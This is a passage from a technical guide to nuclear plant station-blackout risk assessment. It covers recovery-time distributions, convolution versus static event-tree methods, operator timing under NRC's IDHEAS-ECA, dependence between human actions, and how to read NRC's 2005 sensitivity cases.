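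Lee and Kim did this and seemed to get the opposite effect. They let the battery life depend on when operators shed loads, assigned a probability to each of ten shedding times, and reported that the non-recovery probability fell from 0.241 to 0.148. They concluded that taking the variation into account lowers the estimated risk. By Jensen's inequality, variation alone can't lower it, so either the average battery life also went up or there is a mistake.

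The calculation is short, so the table below repeats it. The first three columns come from the published tables, and the fourth is derived from the recovery curve. The table omits the four latest shedding times because their combined probability is about 1 in 70,000.

| Operators shed loads after | Probability | Battery life as printed | P(T > life + 1 hour) | Battery life in reverse order | P(T > life + 1 hour) |
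|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.165 | 1 hour | 0.439 | 10 hours | 0.119 |
| 22.5 minutes | 0.228 | 2 hours | 0.346 | 9 hours | 0.131 |
| 30 minutes | 0.247 | 3 hours | 0.284 | 8 hours | 0.145 |
| 37.5 minutes | 0.202 | 4 hours | 0.241 | 7 hours | 0.162 |
| 45 minutes | 0.116 | 5 hours | 0.208 | 6 hours | 0.182 |
| 52.5 minutes | 0.041 | 7 hours | 0.162 | 5 hours | 0.208 |
| Weighted average | | 3.0 hours | **0.30** | 8.0 hours | **0.148** |

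The printed battery lives give 0.30, which is higher than the fixed-battery figure. An arithmetic slip in the weights can't explain 0.148, because even the 7-hour battery has a probability of 0.162 and longer lives have almost no weight.

The printed table also shows the battery lasting longer the later operators shed load, which is backwards. Reversing the ten battery lives, so that the earliest shedding goes with the 10-hour life, gives the published 0.148 exactly. Lee and Kim most likely did the calculation correctly and printed the row of battery lives in reverse order.

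Their conclusion still needs correcting. The probability fell from 0.241 to 0.148 in the reversed version because the battery lasts 8 hours on average instead of 4. A battery that always lasts 8 hours gives 0.145, so the variation in battery life raised the probability slightly.

A reviewer can quickly catch this kind of problem by checking whether each input moves in a sensible direction and comparing the averaged result with the result at the average input. This comparison separates the effect of the spread from the effect of a changed mean.

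### When a generator fails partway through

So far we have assumed, for simplicity, that the blackout begins when the grid fails. With a convolution, we instead time it from when the last generator fails.

Suppose a plant has one generator, which starts when the grid fails at time 0. Let its failure rate while running be λ per hour. The probability that it fails in a short interval ds around time s is λe^(−λs) ds. The batteries are still full at that point because the generator has kept them charged, so the plant has another d hours, where d is the backup duration plus the time from loss of cooling to core damage. Core damage follows only if the outage, counted from time 0, lasts longer than s + d. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over every possible failure time within the mission time T_m gives the convolution:

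P = ∫₀^T_m λe^(−λs) P(T > s + d) ds

An ordinary event tree uses a simpler product, often called the static method:

P = (1 − e^(−λT_m)) × P(T > d)

The first factor is the chance that the generator fails at any time during the mission. The second treats every such failure as if it happened at time 0. Since P(T > s + d) is at most P(T > d), the static result is at least as large as the convolution for the same mission time.

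With Lee and Kim's recovery curve, a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, a 24-hour mission and d = 5 hours, the static method gives 0.0237 × 0.241 = 0.0057. The convolution gives 0.0022, so the static method overstates the risk by a factor of 2.6. An analyst can calculate the convolution in a spreadsheet with one row for each hour in which the generator might fail.

Korean risk assessments use a shortcut between the two methods. Yoon and Kim (2023) explain in *Estimating the Effects of Offsite Power Recovery Time based on Cutset Analysis* that Korean models treat every diesel that fails while running as if it had failed after 8 hours. Analysts chose 8 hours by averaging the non-recovery probability over a 24-hour mission and erring on the cautious side. In the example above, the resulting 13-hour deadline gives 0.0024, close to the exact 0.0022. Using the average failure time of about 12 hours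 would give 0.0018, which is too low, again because of convexity.

The shortcut works less well for a plant with two diesels, because the blackout doesn't begin until the second one fails. If both fail at random times in a 24-hour mission, the later failure comes after 16 hours on average. Yoon and Kim tested the effect on a Korean model in which operators had 7 hours to restore power once the blackout began. They divided the 24 hours into equal intervals, placed each failure in the middle of its interval, and recalculated the sequences that contributed most. The core damage frequency from blackouts in which a diesel fails while running fell from 1.42E-6 to 1.02E-6 with two intervals, and only slightly further, to 1.01E-6, with six. When they also allowed for the running time of a backup generator that takes over from the diesels, the frequency fell by 47%.

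### A full comparison of the two methods

In *Comparison of event tree/fault tree and convolution approaches in calculating station blackout*, Kim (2023) applied both methods to a plant with more backups. Kim assumed that the grid had failed and the emergency diesels had not started, leaving an alternate diesel generator and a steam-driven pump. The generator had a 0.0294 probability of failing to start, and the pump had a 0.0053 probability. Either could also fail later at a constant rate. Kim used the recovery curve from the example above, a 4-hour battery, 1 hour from loss of cooling to damage and a 24-hour mission.

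| How cooling is lost | Static method | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate diesel and pump both fail to start | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Diesel fails to start, pump fails while running | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| Diesel fails to start, battery runs out | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |
| Diesel fails while running, pump fails to start | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Both fail while running | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Diesel fails while running, battery runs out | 0.0053 | 0.0021 |
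| Total probability of core damage | 0.0163 | 0.0095 |

Kim also simulated 100 million of these accidents with random failure and recovery times. The total agreed with the convolution to within 1%.

The static total is 1.7 times too high. The largest part of the excess comes from the last route, because the static method ignores the time the alternate diesel runs before it fails. The two routes in which the pump fails while running are overestimated by a larger factor, about nine. Analysts usually give the pump the same 24-hour mission time as everything else, which gives it a 14% chance of failing. But if the alternate diesel hasn't started, the pump stops after 4 hours anyway when the battery runs out, and its chance of failing in that time is only 2.5%. The static method raises the estimate further by allowing only 1 hour for recovery after each of these pump failures.

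The same flaw makes the static figure too low in one row. Because the model overstates the pump's failure probability, too few of its scenarios have the pump surviving long enough to run the battery down. Changing the pump's mission time to 4 hours removes this error and lowers the static total to 0.0142. Kim recommends the change even for analysts who keep the static method.

Overstating the risk can misdirect a plant's spending. In the static result, the pump failing while running accounts for 29% of the total, which might persuade a plant to buy a more reliable pump. In the convolution, that failure accounts for 5%, and battery depletion accounts for 93%. Kim (2022), in *Systematic approach and mathematical development for conditional core damage probabilities*, had already warned that cautious simplifications may distort a plant's risk profile and its plans for managing accidents.

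### What a mission time leaves out

Analysts usually stop modeling the accident at 24 hours and assume that the plant is safe from then on, which sets the probability of any later failure to zero.

The static method hides this assumption because its other error, allowing only 1 hour for recovery, overstates the risk. If Kim's mission time were extended indefinitely, the static total would rise to 0.60, since the alternate diesel and the pump would both eventually fail and the method would still allow only that 1 hour. The convolution total would rise only from 0.0095 to 0.0115, because the grid has nearly always returned by the time a late failure happens. Even so, the 24-hour limit leaves out about a sixth of the risk.

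That share grows when outages are long. The table compares the two recovery curves for the earlier single-generator example (λ = 0.001 per hour, d = 5 hours).

| Calculation | Switchyard curve | Weather curve |
|---|---|---|
| Static method, 24-hour mission | 0.0057 | 0.013 |
| Convolution, 24-hour mission | 0.0022 | 0.0078 |
| Convolution, 72-hour mission | 0.0031 | 0.015 |
| Convolution, no time limit | 0.0037 | 0.030 |

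For switchyard outages, the static method is conservative however long the accident lasts, because its 24-hour result is higher than the convolution result with no time limit. For weather-related outages, the static method gives a lower probability than a convolution that follows the accident for three days. The results without a time limit are less certain, because they assume that nobody repairs the generator and they depend on the tail of the recovery curve. For weather-related outages, that curve already predicts more outages longer than a day than the record shows.

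Replacing the static method with a convolution can therefore make an assessment less cautious than it looks, because it removes an overestimate that may have been compensating for a mission time that was too short. An analyst who makes the change should also extend the mission time or show that the plant is safe at 24 hours.

A quick test is to look up the chance that offsite power is still off when the mission time ends. At 24 hours, that chance is 5% on the switchyard curve and 25% on the weather curve, so in one storm outage in four the plant would still be running on its generators when the modeled period ended.

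## Crediting repairs and operator actions

Plant staff can end a blackout, or gain time during one, by repairing a diesel generator, connecting a portable generator or lining up another source of water. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, says most risk models treat recovery and repair in a very simplified way.

Analysts usually take repair times from maintenance records, if they credit repair at all. For actions that rely on working equipment, they use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that people fail to take the correct action in time.

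### The easier of two diesels

Too few diesels had failed in real emergencies for NRC to fit a repair curve to them in 2005. It used the unplanned diesel outages that plants had reported for 1998–2002 instead, and fitted a Weibull distribution:

P(T > t) = exp(−(t / β)^α)

The scale β sets how long repairs take overall, and the shape α sets how the chance of finishing changes as the work goes on. For a single diesel, α is 0.739, β is 15.50 hours and the median repair takes 9.4 hours. Because α is below 1, a repair that has already taken a long time is less likely to finish in the next hour than one that has just begun.

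A blackout at a plant with two diesels ends when either one runs. The NRC therefore simulated pairs of repairs, kept the shorter time from each pair and fitted a second curve to those times. The curve has α = 0.745, β = 6.14 hours and a median of 3.8 hours.

| Repair takes longer than | One diesel | Easier of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 4 hours | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 8 hours | 0.54 | 0.30 |
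| 24 hours | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Each value in the second column is almost exactly the square of the value in the first, because the NRC drew the two repair times independently. The second column assumes that staff can work on both diesels at once or can tell immediately which will be quicker to fix. If they have only one repair team and pick a diesel at random, the first column applies.

It also assumes that the diesels have unrelated faults. With NRC's failure data and a 24-hour mission time, a little over a third of the cases in which both diesels fail have a shared cause. If both diesels have the same repair time in those cases and the rest follow the second column, the chance that neither diesel is back after 8 hours rises from 0.30 to about 0.39. The chance that neither is back after 24 hours doubles to 0.13.

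Routine outages are also a poor model of repair during a blackout. Mechanics would work more urgently, but they would be in the dark and have other emergencies to deal with. To account for this kind of uncertainty, NRC gave both Weibull parameters an error factor of 3, meaning the 95th percentile is three times the median. Increasing the scale parameter alone across that range, from about 2 to 18 hours, raises the probability that a repair takes longer than 8 hours from 0.06 to 0.58.

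### Water supplies at Olkiluoto

Repair data are even scarcer for other equipment. Wallius (2024), in *Determination of Recovery Time Distributions for Water Supply Systems*, derived recovery times for the containment spray, low-pressure core spray and auxiliary feedwater systems at the Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors in Finland. The plant needed them for the part of its risk assessment that covers accidents after core damage.

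Wallius grouped the accidents by the state of the plant at core damage and took the 100 most significant minimal cut sets from each group, where a minimal cut set is a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the damage. A script searched each set for failures that would disable the water system and recorded the shortest recovery time that would restore it. In one example, three pumps have failed from a common cause and a fourth is out for maintenance. Wallius judged that the failed pumps could be restored sooner than the one in maintenance, and entered 8 hours.

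The individual repair times came from the plant's risk model or from the analyst's estimate. For a common-cause failure, Wallius doubled the time for one component, reasoning that several simultaneous repairs take longer than one but overlap to some extent. The factor of two is a judgement that affects the results. If repair times are exponentially distributed, doubling the mean from 4 to 8 hours raises the chance of missing an 8-hour deadline from 0.14 to 0.37.

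Wallius next treated each recorded time as the mean of an exponential distribution, drew random samples and fitted a lognormal curve to them. The fit was good in 16 of 27 combinations of system and accident group. It failed where earthquakes or fires dominated.

Wallius assumed a recovery time of 48 hours after severe earthquakes because the systems most likely could not be recovered at all. But an exponential distribution with a mean of 48 hours gives a 39% chance of recovery within a day, which is a larger problem than the fit. An analyst who believes that recovery is impossible should enter a recovery probability of zero, because a long mean recovery time still gives credit for recovery.

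### Time required and time available

For operator actions, the current NRC method is set out in NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. It splits the probability of failure into P_c, the chance that people get the action wrong even with enough time, and P_t, the chance that they run out of time:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

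The time available starts when operators receive and acknowledge the cue to act, and ends when the action can no longer prevent the damage. The time required starts at the same cue but ends only when the plant reaches the condition that counts as success, which may be long after someone opens a valve or starts a pump. The table groups the main contributions that NRC lists.

| Stage | What takes the time | What can lengthen it |
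|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reaching an instrument, reading it, confirming and reporting the reading | Poor visibility, unfamiliar instruments |
| Deciding | Waiting for a trend, resolving conflicting readings, getting authorization | Several emergencies at once, decision-makers in different places |
| Travelling | Reaching the site, fetching tools, moving equipment | Bad weather, a blocked route, security doors |
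| Doing | Carrying out the steps, waiting for the plant to respond | Missing keys or fuel, radiation limits, inexperienced staff |

Both times are uncertain, so the analyst needs the probability that one exceeds the other. For independent times, NRC averages the chance of being too slow over every possible time available:

P_t = P(T_required > T_available) = ∫ P(T_required > t) f_available(t) dt

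where f_available is the probability density of the time available. If both times are lognormal with medians m_r (required) and m_a (available), the integral has a simple solution:

P_t = 1 − Φ( ln(m_a / m_r) / √(σ_r² + σ_a²) )

In NRC's example, crews need 20 minutes at the median and 24 at the 95th percentile. They have 30 minutes at the median and 35 at the 95th percentile. Dividing the log of each ratio by 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard bell curve, gives σ_r = ln(24/20) / 1.645 = 0.111 and σ_a = ln(35/30) / 1.645 = 0.094. The combined spread is 0.145, and ln(30/20) = 0.405 is 2.79 times that, so P_t is 0.0026. (NRC's simulation, with rounded inputs, gave 0.0029.)

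Fixing the time available at 30 minutes lowers P_t by a factor of about 20, to 0.00013. The NRC warns that a fixed value leads to an underestimate, for much the same reason that a fixed battery life does.

The shape of the distribution also matters. When NRC used a Weibull distribution for the time available, with the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal, P_t was 0.025. Those two percentiles do little to constrain the unusually short times, which are the ones that cause failure. The 1st percentile is 19 minutes under the Weibull distribution and 24 minutes under the lognormal. An analyst would do better to estimate the 5th percentile of the time available than the 95th.

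Assessments often contain only single estimates of the time required and the time available. For the time required, *IDHEAS-ECA*'s default is to treat the estimate as the median and set σ_r to 0.28, a value derived from actions inside control rooms. NRC cautions that this value may be too optimistic elsewhere. In *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, Chang (2024) of NRC reports that there is little timing data for work outside control rooms and even less information about how the time available varies. Chang suggests using fixed values for the time available until better guidance exists. A cautious analyst can choose a value near the short end of the plausible range.

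### Connecting a portable generator

After Fukushima, the nuclear industry developed diverse and flexible coping strategies (FLEX), which include bringing portable pumps and generators to a damaged plant. Lim (2018), in *A conceptual comparative study of FLEX strategies*, modelled two mobile gas turbine generators for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. The small one recharges the batteries so the steam-driven pump can keep running. The large one restores AC power to a safety bus.

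Lim gave operators 480 minutes from the start of the blackout, based on an 8-hour battery. Recognizing the situation takes 60 minutes, reading the instructions and preparing takes 30, and moving, connecting and starting the generator takes 150, which leaves a margin of 240 minutes. Lim used the margin to show that the action was feasible, but didn't include the probability of running late in the result. Lim estimated the chance of human error from the steps in the procedure, following 2016 guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body.

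The NRC formula can supply it. After the first hour, the crew has 420 minutes for a job that takes 180. The spreads in this table are illustrative.

| Assumption | P_t |
|---|---|
| Default spread of 0.28, time available fixed | 0.0012 |
| Also a 1-in-20 chance that the battery lasts 6 hours or less | 0.0073 |
| Also a wider spread in the time required (95th percentile twice the median) | 0.035 |
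| Also debris that doubles the 150 minutes of deployment | 0.30 |

Even with a four-hour margin, the failure probability in the last row is almost one in three, although the crew would typically still have an hour and a half to spare.

In Lim's model, the generators can affect only one accident sequence. The small generator reduces that sequence's frequency from 2.6E-7 to 3.5E-9 a year, and the large one reduces it to 3.9E-8. With a P_t of 0.035, the small generator would leave nearly 5% of the sequence's original frequency instead of 1.3%. The total blackout damage frequency, 9.7E-7, would increase by only about 1%, because other sequences make up nearly all of it.

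The small generator's advantage depends a lot on the choice of equipment data. No failure records existed for these machines, so Lim gave the small generator the failure rates of a diesel generator and the large one those of an installed combustion turbine. With those rates, the large generator fails to start 5.1% of the time and the small one 0.3%. The published human error probabilities, 0.020 for the small generator and 0.0054 for the large one, are probably swapped. If human error alone caused 2.0% of attempts with the small generator to fail, using it couldn't reduce the sequence's frequency to 1.3% of its original value. Lim also writes that human failure makes the large generator less reliable.

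*IDHEAS-ECA* explicitly covers portable equipment. Chang reports that when an NRC working group applied it, every action for ordinary internal accidents needed only one critical task, while using portable equipment needed several, such as transporting it, setting it up and operating it. Each task adds a chance of failure, so an analyst who models the whole deployment as a single step will tend to underestimate the risk.

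### When several actions share a weakness

The most serious error in crediting recovery is to multiply the failure probabilities of several actions as if they were independent. Suppose operators can either connect a portable generator or line up a separate water supply, and each action fails 2% of the time. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.0004 that both fail. But if 0.5 percentage points of each 2% come from a shared cause, such as a blocked access road or operators failing to recognize that the blackout will be long, the probability that both fail is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.015², or about 0.0052, which is 13 times the product.

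Sharing staff can be worse because one job delays the other. If the crew in the generator example must first finish another three-hour job, and the two jobs run fast or slow together, the median time required becomes 360 minutes. With the spreads from the third row of the table, P_t increases from 0.035 to 0.37.

Equipment failures can also be linked. At Olkiluoto, Wallius found dependencies of 97% to 99% between the three water systems for one group of accidents that begin with a coolant leak. In these accidents, if one system has failed, the others have almost certainly failed from the same faults and have the same recovery time. Crediting each system with a separate chance of recovery would therefore count one repair three times.

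Multiplying non-recovery probabilities is easier to defend for diesel repair and grid restoration, because plant mechanics repair the diesel and the grid operator's crews restore power. A storm can still slow both jobs.

THERP, a 1983 method that Lim used for errors in carrying out steps, sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence. The table applies THERP's formulas to two actions that each fail with probability p = 0.02.

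| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has | Value | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.069 | 0.0014 |
| Medium | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.020 |

The choice of dependence level changes the result by up to a factor of 50. NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, replaces the levels with questions about what the actions have in common. Chang lists five links: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. The analyst first decides whether the actions are independent or completely dependent. For anything in between, NRC offers a rough screening value or a detailed analysis of how the first failure changes the conditions for the second.

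Analysts can also give too much credit for operators catching their own mistakes. The NRC allows such credit only if operators can still correct the failed step, a signal reveals the mistake early enough, and someone is responsible for watching for that signal. The basic error probabilities in *IDHEAS-ECA* already include self-checking and checks by colleagues, so even when these conditions are met, a separate reduction for those checks would count them twice.

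### Floors on joint error probabilities

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several human actions can make it look almost impossible for all of them to fail. If three independent actions each fail 1% of the time, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. Many analysts therefore set a minimum for the probability that all the human actions in one cut set fail. Published minimums range from 1E-4 to 1E-6. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has proposed values that depend on the context. Another guideline sets the minimum at 1E-5, based partly on the rate of cardiac death among middle-aged men.

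Critics call the floors arbitrary because they are derived from a death rate, which limits how reliable one operator can be but is little guide to whether a whole crew will misread an accident. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Statistical evidence of minimum human error probability for an emergency event*, looked for a firmer basis in simulator records.

A floor can also distort the results. A floor of 1E-5 makes the calculated probability in the three-action example ten times higher. If better training cut one of the error rates from 1% to 0.1%, the assessment would show no benefit. Applying a floor to many cut sets can push unimportant combinations up the ranking.

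A floor also misses the more common mistake. In the shared-diagnosis example, multiplying the probabilities as if the actions were independent gave 0.0004. The true figure was 13 times higher, but a floor of 1E-5 would have changed nothing because 0.0004 is already well above it. A floor guards against implausibly small numbers, but the analyst still has to look for what the actions share. EPRI moved in that direction in 2025 with a method that starts from credible causes that could defeat several actions at once and gives each resulting combination its own probability.

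## Changing one duration at a time and reading the result

An analyst can easily rerun a model with one duration changed and everything else at its baseline value, but choosing a value worth testing and judging whether the change in the result matters are harder.

### From a list of durations to a rerun

1. List every duration in the model, including those inside other inputs. A 4-hour battery life, for example, usually contains an assumption about how soon operators shed loads.
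2. Choose an alternative for each duration, and write down the evidence for it before running anything.
3. Change one duration everywhere it appears, and rerun the whole model.
4. Report the ratio of the new damage frequency to the baseline, the absolute change per year, and the percentage change in total core damage frequency.

For a plant with a 4-hour battery, the list might look like this:

| Duration | Baseline | Alternative to test | Evidence for the alternative |
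|---|---|---|---|
| Return of offsite power | National composite curve | Curve weighted by the plant's own causes of outage | Local storm and grid records |
| Backup duration | 4 hours | 6 hours | Battery tests and timed load-shedding drills |
| Loss of cooling to core damage | 1 hour | Result of a simulation of the plant | The simulation |
| Diesel repair | Easier of two diesels | One diesel | Number of repair crews on site |
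| Mission time | 24 hours | 72 hours | Share of outages still going after a day |

A change in assumed battery life has to be applied to every part of the model that depends on it. Longer battery life allows more time for grid power to return and for mechanics to repair a diesel generator. Many diesel generators need battery power to start, as NRC points out, so repairing one of these after the batteries run out is of no use.

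The next table uses Lee and Kim's curve for grid recovery, with 1 hour from loss of cooling to core damage, and NRC's 2005 curve for the easier of two diesel repairs. It treats the two recoveries as independent.

| Battery life | Offsite power still off an hour after the battery dies | No diesel repaired before the battery dies | Both | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
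| 4 hours (baseline) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 6 hours | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.068 | 0.59 |

An analyst who shortened the battery life only in the grid calculation would report a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

The rerun should also start from the event trees and fault trees, not from a saved list of cut sets. PRA software discards cut sets below a cut-off frequency, such as 1E-9 a year. A longer recovery time can raise the frequency of some discarded cut sets above the cut-off, but recalculating the saved list would still leave them out.

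### Which alternatives are worth testing

A large model contains far more assumptions than anyone could usefully test. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009; current edition 2017) gives a way to narrow them down. An assumption is a source of uncertainty if experts have not agreed on how to handle the issue and a different choice would change the results. NRC gives battery depletion time as an example, because the analyst may have no data on how long operators take to shed loads.

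Such an assumption is "key" only if it could influence the decision that the assessment supports. The same assumed battery life might be key to a request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer but irrelevant to a study of pipe breaks.

Analysts do not need to test alternatives to what NRC calls a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. NRC's examples include the Westinghouse model of seal leakage from the main coolant pumps. This exemption needs care in a study of durations, because seal leakage sets the deadline for recovery in many blackout sequences. NRC notes that a consensus model still has uncertainty, which the analyst should include in the distributions of its parameters.

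Alternative assumptions have to be reasonable. NRC explains the term in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers plants that use risk results to justify changing their licensing basis, the requirements they operate under. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. NRC expects applicants to look for alternatives that would move the result towards unacceptable risk, but not to search exhaustively.

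Whether to test a longer or shorter battery life depends on where the baseline came from. If the model uses the cautious figure from the plant's licensing analysis, NRC suggests lengthening it by 50% to represent what operators could do to save power. If the model already assumes successful load shedding, NRC suggests shortening the battery life by 50%, because operators under stress might not complete every step. Analysts also commonly multiply or divide an input by 2, 5 or 10, but NRC considers such runs meaningful only if something known about the issue justifies the factor.

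An analyst can sometimes avoid searching for realistic alternatives by setting the probability of the doubtful event to 1 and checking whether the result would still be acceptable. The event's risk achievement worth is the total frequency with the event certain, divided by the baseline total. In NRC's example, the baseline is 3.0E-5 a year and the highest acceptable value is 5.0E-5, so the analyst can dismiss any single event with a risk achievement worth below 1.7.

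The 2005 averages allow a rough version of this test for recovery time. If no blackout ever ended before the fuel was damaged, blackouts would cause core damage at 5.4E-5 a year instead of 3.0E-6, and the total would rise from 1.7E-5 to 6.8E-5, four times the baseline. That is still below 1E-4, NRC's reference level for total core damage frequency, so no assumption about blackout recovery could by itself take the average reactor past that level. For the average BWR/5 or BWR/6 boiling water reactor, the same calculation gives 1.2E-4, so an analyst would need to test realistic alternative recovery times.

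(The software usually offers a choice between setting an event's probability to 1 and marking it as logically true. NRC advises against the second, which can remove whole branches of a fault tree and lose cut sets.)

### The 2005 results in full

The NRC ran 14 sensitivity cases on its models of the 103 American reactors. The frequencies below are point estimates, averaged across the fleet and given per reactor critical year. The first four cases after the baseline each change a duration.

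| Case | Blackout core damage frequency | Ratio to baseline | Total core damage frequency | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.99E-6 | 1.00 | 1.71E-5 | |
| Recovery curve from actual reconnection times | 6.98E-6 | 2.33 | 2.13E-5 | +25% |
| Recovery curve with a longer allowance for reconnection | 3.20E-6 | 1.07 | 1.73E-5 | +1% |
| Recovery curve from outages at running reactors only | 2.69E-6 | 0.90 | 1.68E-5 | −2% |
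| Diesel mission time of 8 hours instead of 24 | 1.57E-6 | 0.53 | 1.56E-5 | −9% |
| Diesel unreliability doubled | 8.18E-6 | 2.74 | 2.27E-5 | +33% |
| Diesel unreliability halved | 1.41E-6 | 0.47 | 1.54E-5 | −10% |
| Extra 14-day diesel outages | 3.92E-6 | 1.31 | 1.81E-5 | +6% |
| Inputs from Baranowsky's 1988 report | 1.12E-5 | 3.75 | 2.74E-5 | +60% |
| The same, but with 2005 diesel data | 3.51E-6 | 1.17 | 1.86E-5 | +9% |
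| Inputs from a study of 1980–1996 outages | 9.01E-6 | 3.01 | 2.38E-5 | +39% |
| The same, but with 2005 diesel data | 4.30E-6 | 1.44 | 1.87E-5 | +9% |
| May to September | 6.24E-6 | 2.09 | 2.10E-5 | +23% |
| October to April | 9.50E-7 | 0.32 | 1.47E-5 | −14% |
| Each plant's own frequency of power loss | 2.71E-6 | 0.91 | 1.68E-5 | −2% |

Of the duration changes, redefining recovery had the largest effect. When NRC used the times at which operators actually reconnected offsite power, instead of the times at which they could have, the blackout damage frequency rose by a factor of 2.3. The entire increase came from the probability of failing to cope, which rose from 0.055 to 0.129.

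The NRC preferred the potential times because plants with working diesels often delay reconnecting. The 6.98E-6 result is therefore useful as an upper bound but is a poor alternative to the baseline.

The potential times rest partly on judgement, which NRC also tested. It had generally added 15, 10 or 5 minutes to the time at which the switchyard had power. Doubling those allowances raised the blackout damage frequency by only 7%. A few extra minutes matter little against deadlines of several hours, but if reconnection took an hour longer than assumed, the chance of missing a 2-hour deadline would rise from 0.32 to 0.53 on the 2005 composite curve.

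The NRC ran the third recovery case because reviewers of the draft thought restoration times might differ for operating reactors. The result fell by 10%. A rerun with current data might show a larger drop, because outages since 1997 have tended to last longer at reactors that were already shut down.

Shortening the mission time to 8 hours nearly halved the blackout damage frequency. Eight hours matches the average time diesels ran in actual emergencies, but using it as the mission time assumes that no diesel fails after that. The result therefore measures the effect of the mission time and is not a better estimate of the risk.

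Switching to actual reconnection times had nearly as large an effect on the blackout damage frequency as making every diesel in the country twice as unreliable. For the diesel comparison, NRC doubled the chances that a diesel fails to start, fails in its first hour, fails later or is out for maintenance, and the blackout damage frequency almost tripled. If two diesels fail independently, doubling each probability makes the joint failure four times as likely, while failures with a common cause only double. Halving the unreliability helps less than this pattern would suggest, because operator errors and failures in supporting systems remain.

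No case changed the battery life, the time from loss of cooling to damage or the diesel repair curve. The table therefore does not show the effect of half of the durations that determine whether recovery comes in time, and their absence is not evidence that they matter less.

NRC prints three factors for each case: the frequency of power loss, the probability that emergency power fails and the probability that coping fails. Their product matches the printed blackout frequency in every case except October to April, where the factors give 6.5E-7 instead of 9.5E-7. One of them is probably a misprint.

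### Why the total moves less than the blackout figure

A 2.3-fold increase in blackout risk raised total core damage frequency by only 25%, because blackouts made up only 17.5% of the total to begin with. If s is the share of the total that comes from blackouts and r is the ratio by which blackout risk changes, then

change in total ≈ s × (r − 1) = 0.175 × 1.33 = 0.23

The remaining percentage point or so comes from accidents in which the plant loses offsite power but the diesels work. Grid recovery also affects some of these accidents, so their frequency rose from 5.5E-7 to 7.5E-7. An analyst who scaled only the blackout result, instead of rerunning the model, would have missed this increase.

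The share of risk that comes from blackouts varies widely between plants. It is about 28% at the oldest class of boiling water reactors and about 10% at Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops. If blackout risk rose by the same factor of 2.3 at both, their total risk would go up by 38% and 13%. NRC notes that blackouts have contributed more than 70% of the risk in some plants' analyses, and the same increase would nearly double the total at those plants.

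Both the ratio and the percentage are needed. The ratio shows how strongly blackout risk depends on the assumption, but it would be just as large at a plant where blackouts add little to the total risk. The percentage depends on what else the model includes. The 2005 total, for example, left out fires, earthquakes and floods. Adding accidents unrelated to offsite power would lower the percentage for the same 2.3-fold increase.

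The absolute change avoids both problems. Here it is 4.2E-6 per reactor critical year, or one more core damage accident in about 240,000 years of reactor operation. With 103 reactors running, that would be one more accident about every 2,300 years.

### Rerunning the models with older data

NRC also put older data into the 2005 models to see what had changed since the 1980s. The factors show how much of the difference comes from each source:

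| Inputs | Losses of offsite power per reactor critical year | Emergency power fails | Coping fails | Blackout core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 baseline | 0.0359 | 0.00151 | 0.0552 | 2.99E-6 |
| 1988 report, with 2005 diesel data | 0.116 | 0.00151 | 0.0200 | 3.51E-6 |
| 1988 report, all inputs | 0.116 | 0.00439 | 0.0220 | 1.12E-5 |
| 1980–1996 study, with 2005 diesel data | 0.0506 | 0.00151 | 0.0563 | 4.30E-6 |
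| 1980–1996 study, all inputs | 0.0506 | 0.00322 | 0.0553 | 9.01E-6 |

In the 1988 data, plants lost offsite power 3.2 times as often as in the 2005 data, but they got it back much sooner, so the probability of failing to cope was 0.36 times as high. The two differences nearly cancel, since 3.2 × 0.36 is about 1.2. Most of the improvement since the 1980s therefore came from the diesels, as NRC concluded.

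The cancellation is less complete than it appears from the blackout figures. With the 1988 outage data, accidents in which the diesels work are almost three times as frequent as in the baseline, at 1.55E-6 a year. This increase accounts for two-thirds of the 1.5E-6 difference in total core damage frequency. The cancellation also doesn't occur in the comparison with the 1980–1996 study, because that study's inputs give almost the same coping probability as in 2005 but 41% more losses of power.

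Updating only the frequency from its 1988 value to its 2005 value would cut the estimated risk by more than two-thirds, while updating only the recovery times would almost triple it. The frequency and the recovery times come from the same outage records, so an analyst who adopts a new edition of those records should update both inputs together.

The earlier toy calculation gave operators 7 hours if the steam-driven pump worked and 1 hour if it failed. With the composite curve from Johnson and Ma's 2023 update, the probability of failing to cope in that calculation rises from 0.034 to 0.098. After accounting for the lower frequency of losses, blackout risk is 1.9 times as high as before. Updating the frequency alone would make blackout risk appear to fall by 34%. The calculation is too simple to give an estimate for the fleet, but the result is a good reason to rerun the real models.

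### When a shift changes a decision

EPRI says the purpose of an uncertainty assessment is to provide reasonable assurance that uncertainty in the results does not unduly influence the decision. To apply that standard, the analyst has to know at what result the decision would change.

For a plant that wants to alter its licensing basis, NRC sets out the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174. NRC's list of guides shows the revision of January 2018 as the latest. The guide compares the increase in core damage frequency with two boundaries:

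| Increase per reactor year | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1E-6 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1E-4 |
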